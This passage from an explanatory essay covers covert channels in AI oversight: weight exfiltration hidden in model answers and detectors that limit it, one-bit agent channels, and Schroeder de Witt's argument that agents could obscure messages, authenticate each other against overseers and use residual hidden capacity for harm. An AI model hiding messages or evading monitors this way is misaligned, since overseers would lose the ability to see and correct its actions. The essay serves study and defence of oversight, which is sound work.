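The channel that leaks the key is 100,000 times slower but much more dangerous. Gligor suggested limiting leaks of the key to 0.002 bits per second, so that the key would expire before anyone could receive all of it.

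Stealing the weights of a large AI model, like stealing the satellite images, requires moving a huge amount of data. Anthropic has therefore limited how fast data can leave the systems that hold its models' weights. A thief who controlled one of those systems might instead hide the weights in the model's ordinary answers to users. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking the answers against a trusted copy of the model. In a test on one model, this reduced the information a thief could hide by more than 99.5%. The paper estimates that stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

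Even at that rate, up to about five gigabytes could leak every day, far more than a thief would need for a list of passwords. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested another detector and reached a similar conclusion. The slow leaks the detector missed might take too long to steal a whole model but could still reveal small secrets.

Some AI agent designs rely on very narrow channels. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes an agent that queries a separate, isolated model about untrusted text. The agent may be allowed to act on a yes-or-no answer, because the text can then influence it by only one bit. That seems safe enough if the question is whether an email mentions a meeting, but much less safe if the question is whether to pay an invoice.

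### Whether better overseers would help

Schroeder de Witt's argument is conceptual, and he reports no experiment. He cites other researchers' work to support its assumptions, including evidence that agents can hide messages in ordinary text. He also predicts that the problem will get worse as agents become more capable, because planning, using tools and understanding other agents help with both ordinary work and secret coordination.

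Schroeder de Witt argues that agents can respond as overseers become more capable. If overseers get better at understanding messages, agents can obscure them. If overseers run better tests, agents can authenticate each other so that an overseer can't pose as one of them. If overseers find more hidden channels, agents can use whatever capacity remains for the most harmful fact. He expects overseers to improve mainly at controlling information, and agents to improve at turning a little information into harm.

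This reply shows that agents could respond to a better overseer, but not that they would usually win. Greater ability also may not always help agents coordinate. In Aharon and colleagues' results, giving OpenAI's GPT-oss models more time to reason didn't improve their coordination and sometimes made it worse. The larger model often wrote a long explanation and then chose the first option on the list, even though the researchers had shuffled the options.

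The customer also has an advantage that Schroeder de Witt doesn't discuss. If everyone knows that default is the most damaging fact, she knows what leak to test for. She could give the program two versions of her record that differ only in whether she is likely to default, and see whether the bill changes. She could also compare many customers' bills with their later defaults. A secret key could disguise that pattern, but unless the program and its owner already shared one, they would struggle to establish one through messages with only two possible values. Narrowing the channel can therefore make a leak easier to test for, even when it doesn't make the leak less harmful.

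She may be able to avoid the problem altogether by leaving her missed payments out of the data she gives the program, if it can do its job without them. A flat fee would also stop the bill from revealing anything, but the owner could no longer charge more for larger jobs.

Schroeder de Witt would rather limit the harm directly, by designing systems in which undetected messages can't do unacceptable damage. He suggests changing agents' incentives and controlling what they know in common, though he acknowledges that it is unclear how to control this shared knowledge. An overseer could also look for a leak's effects, such as lenders suddenly turning a customer down, but by then the customer may already have lost the loan.
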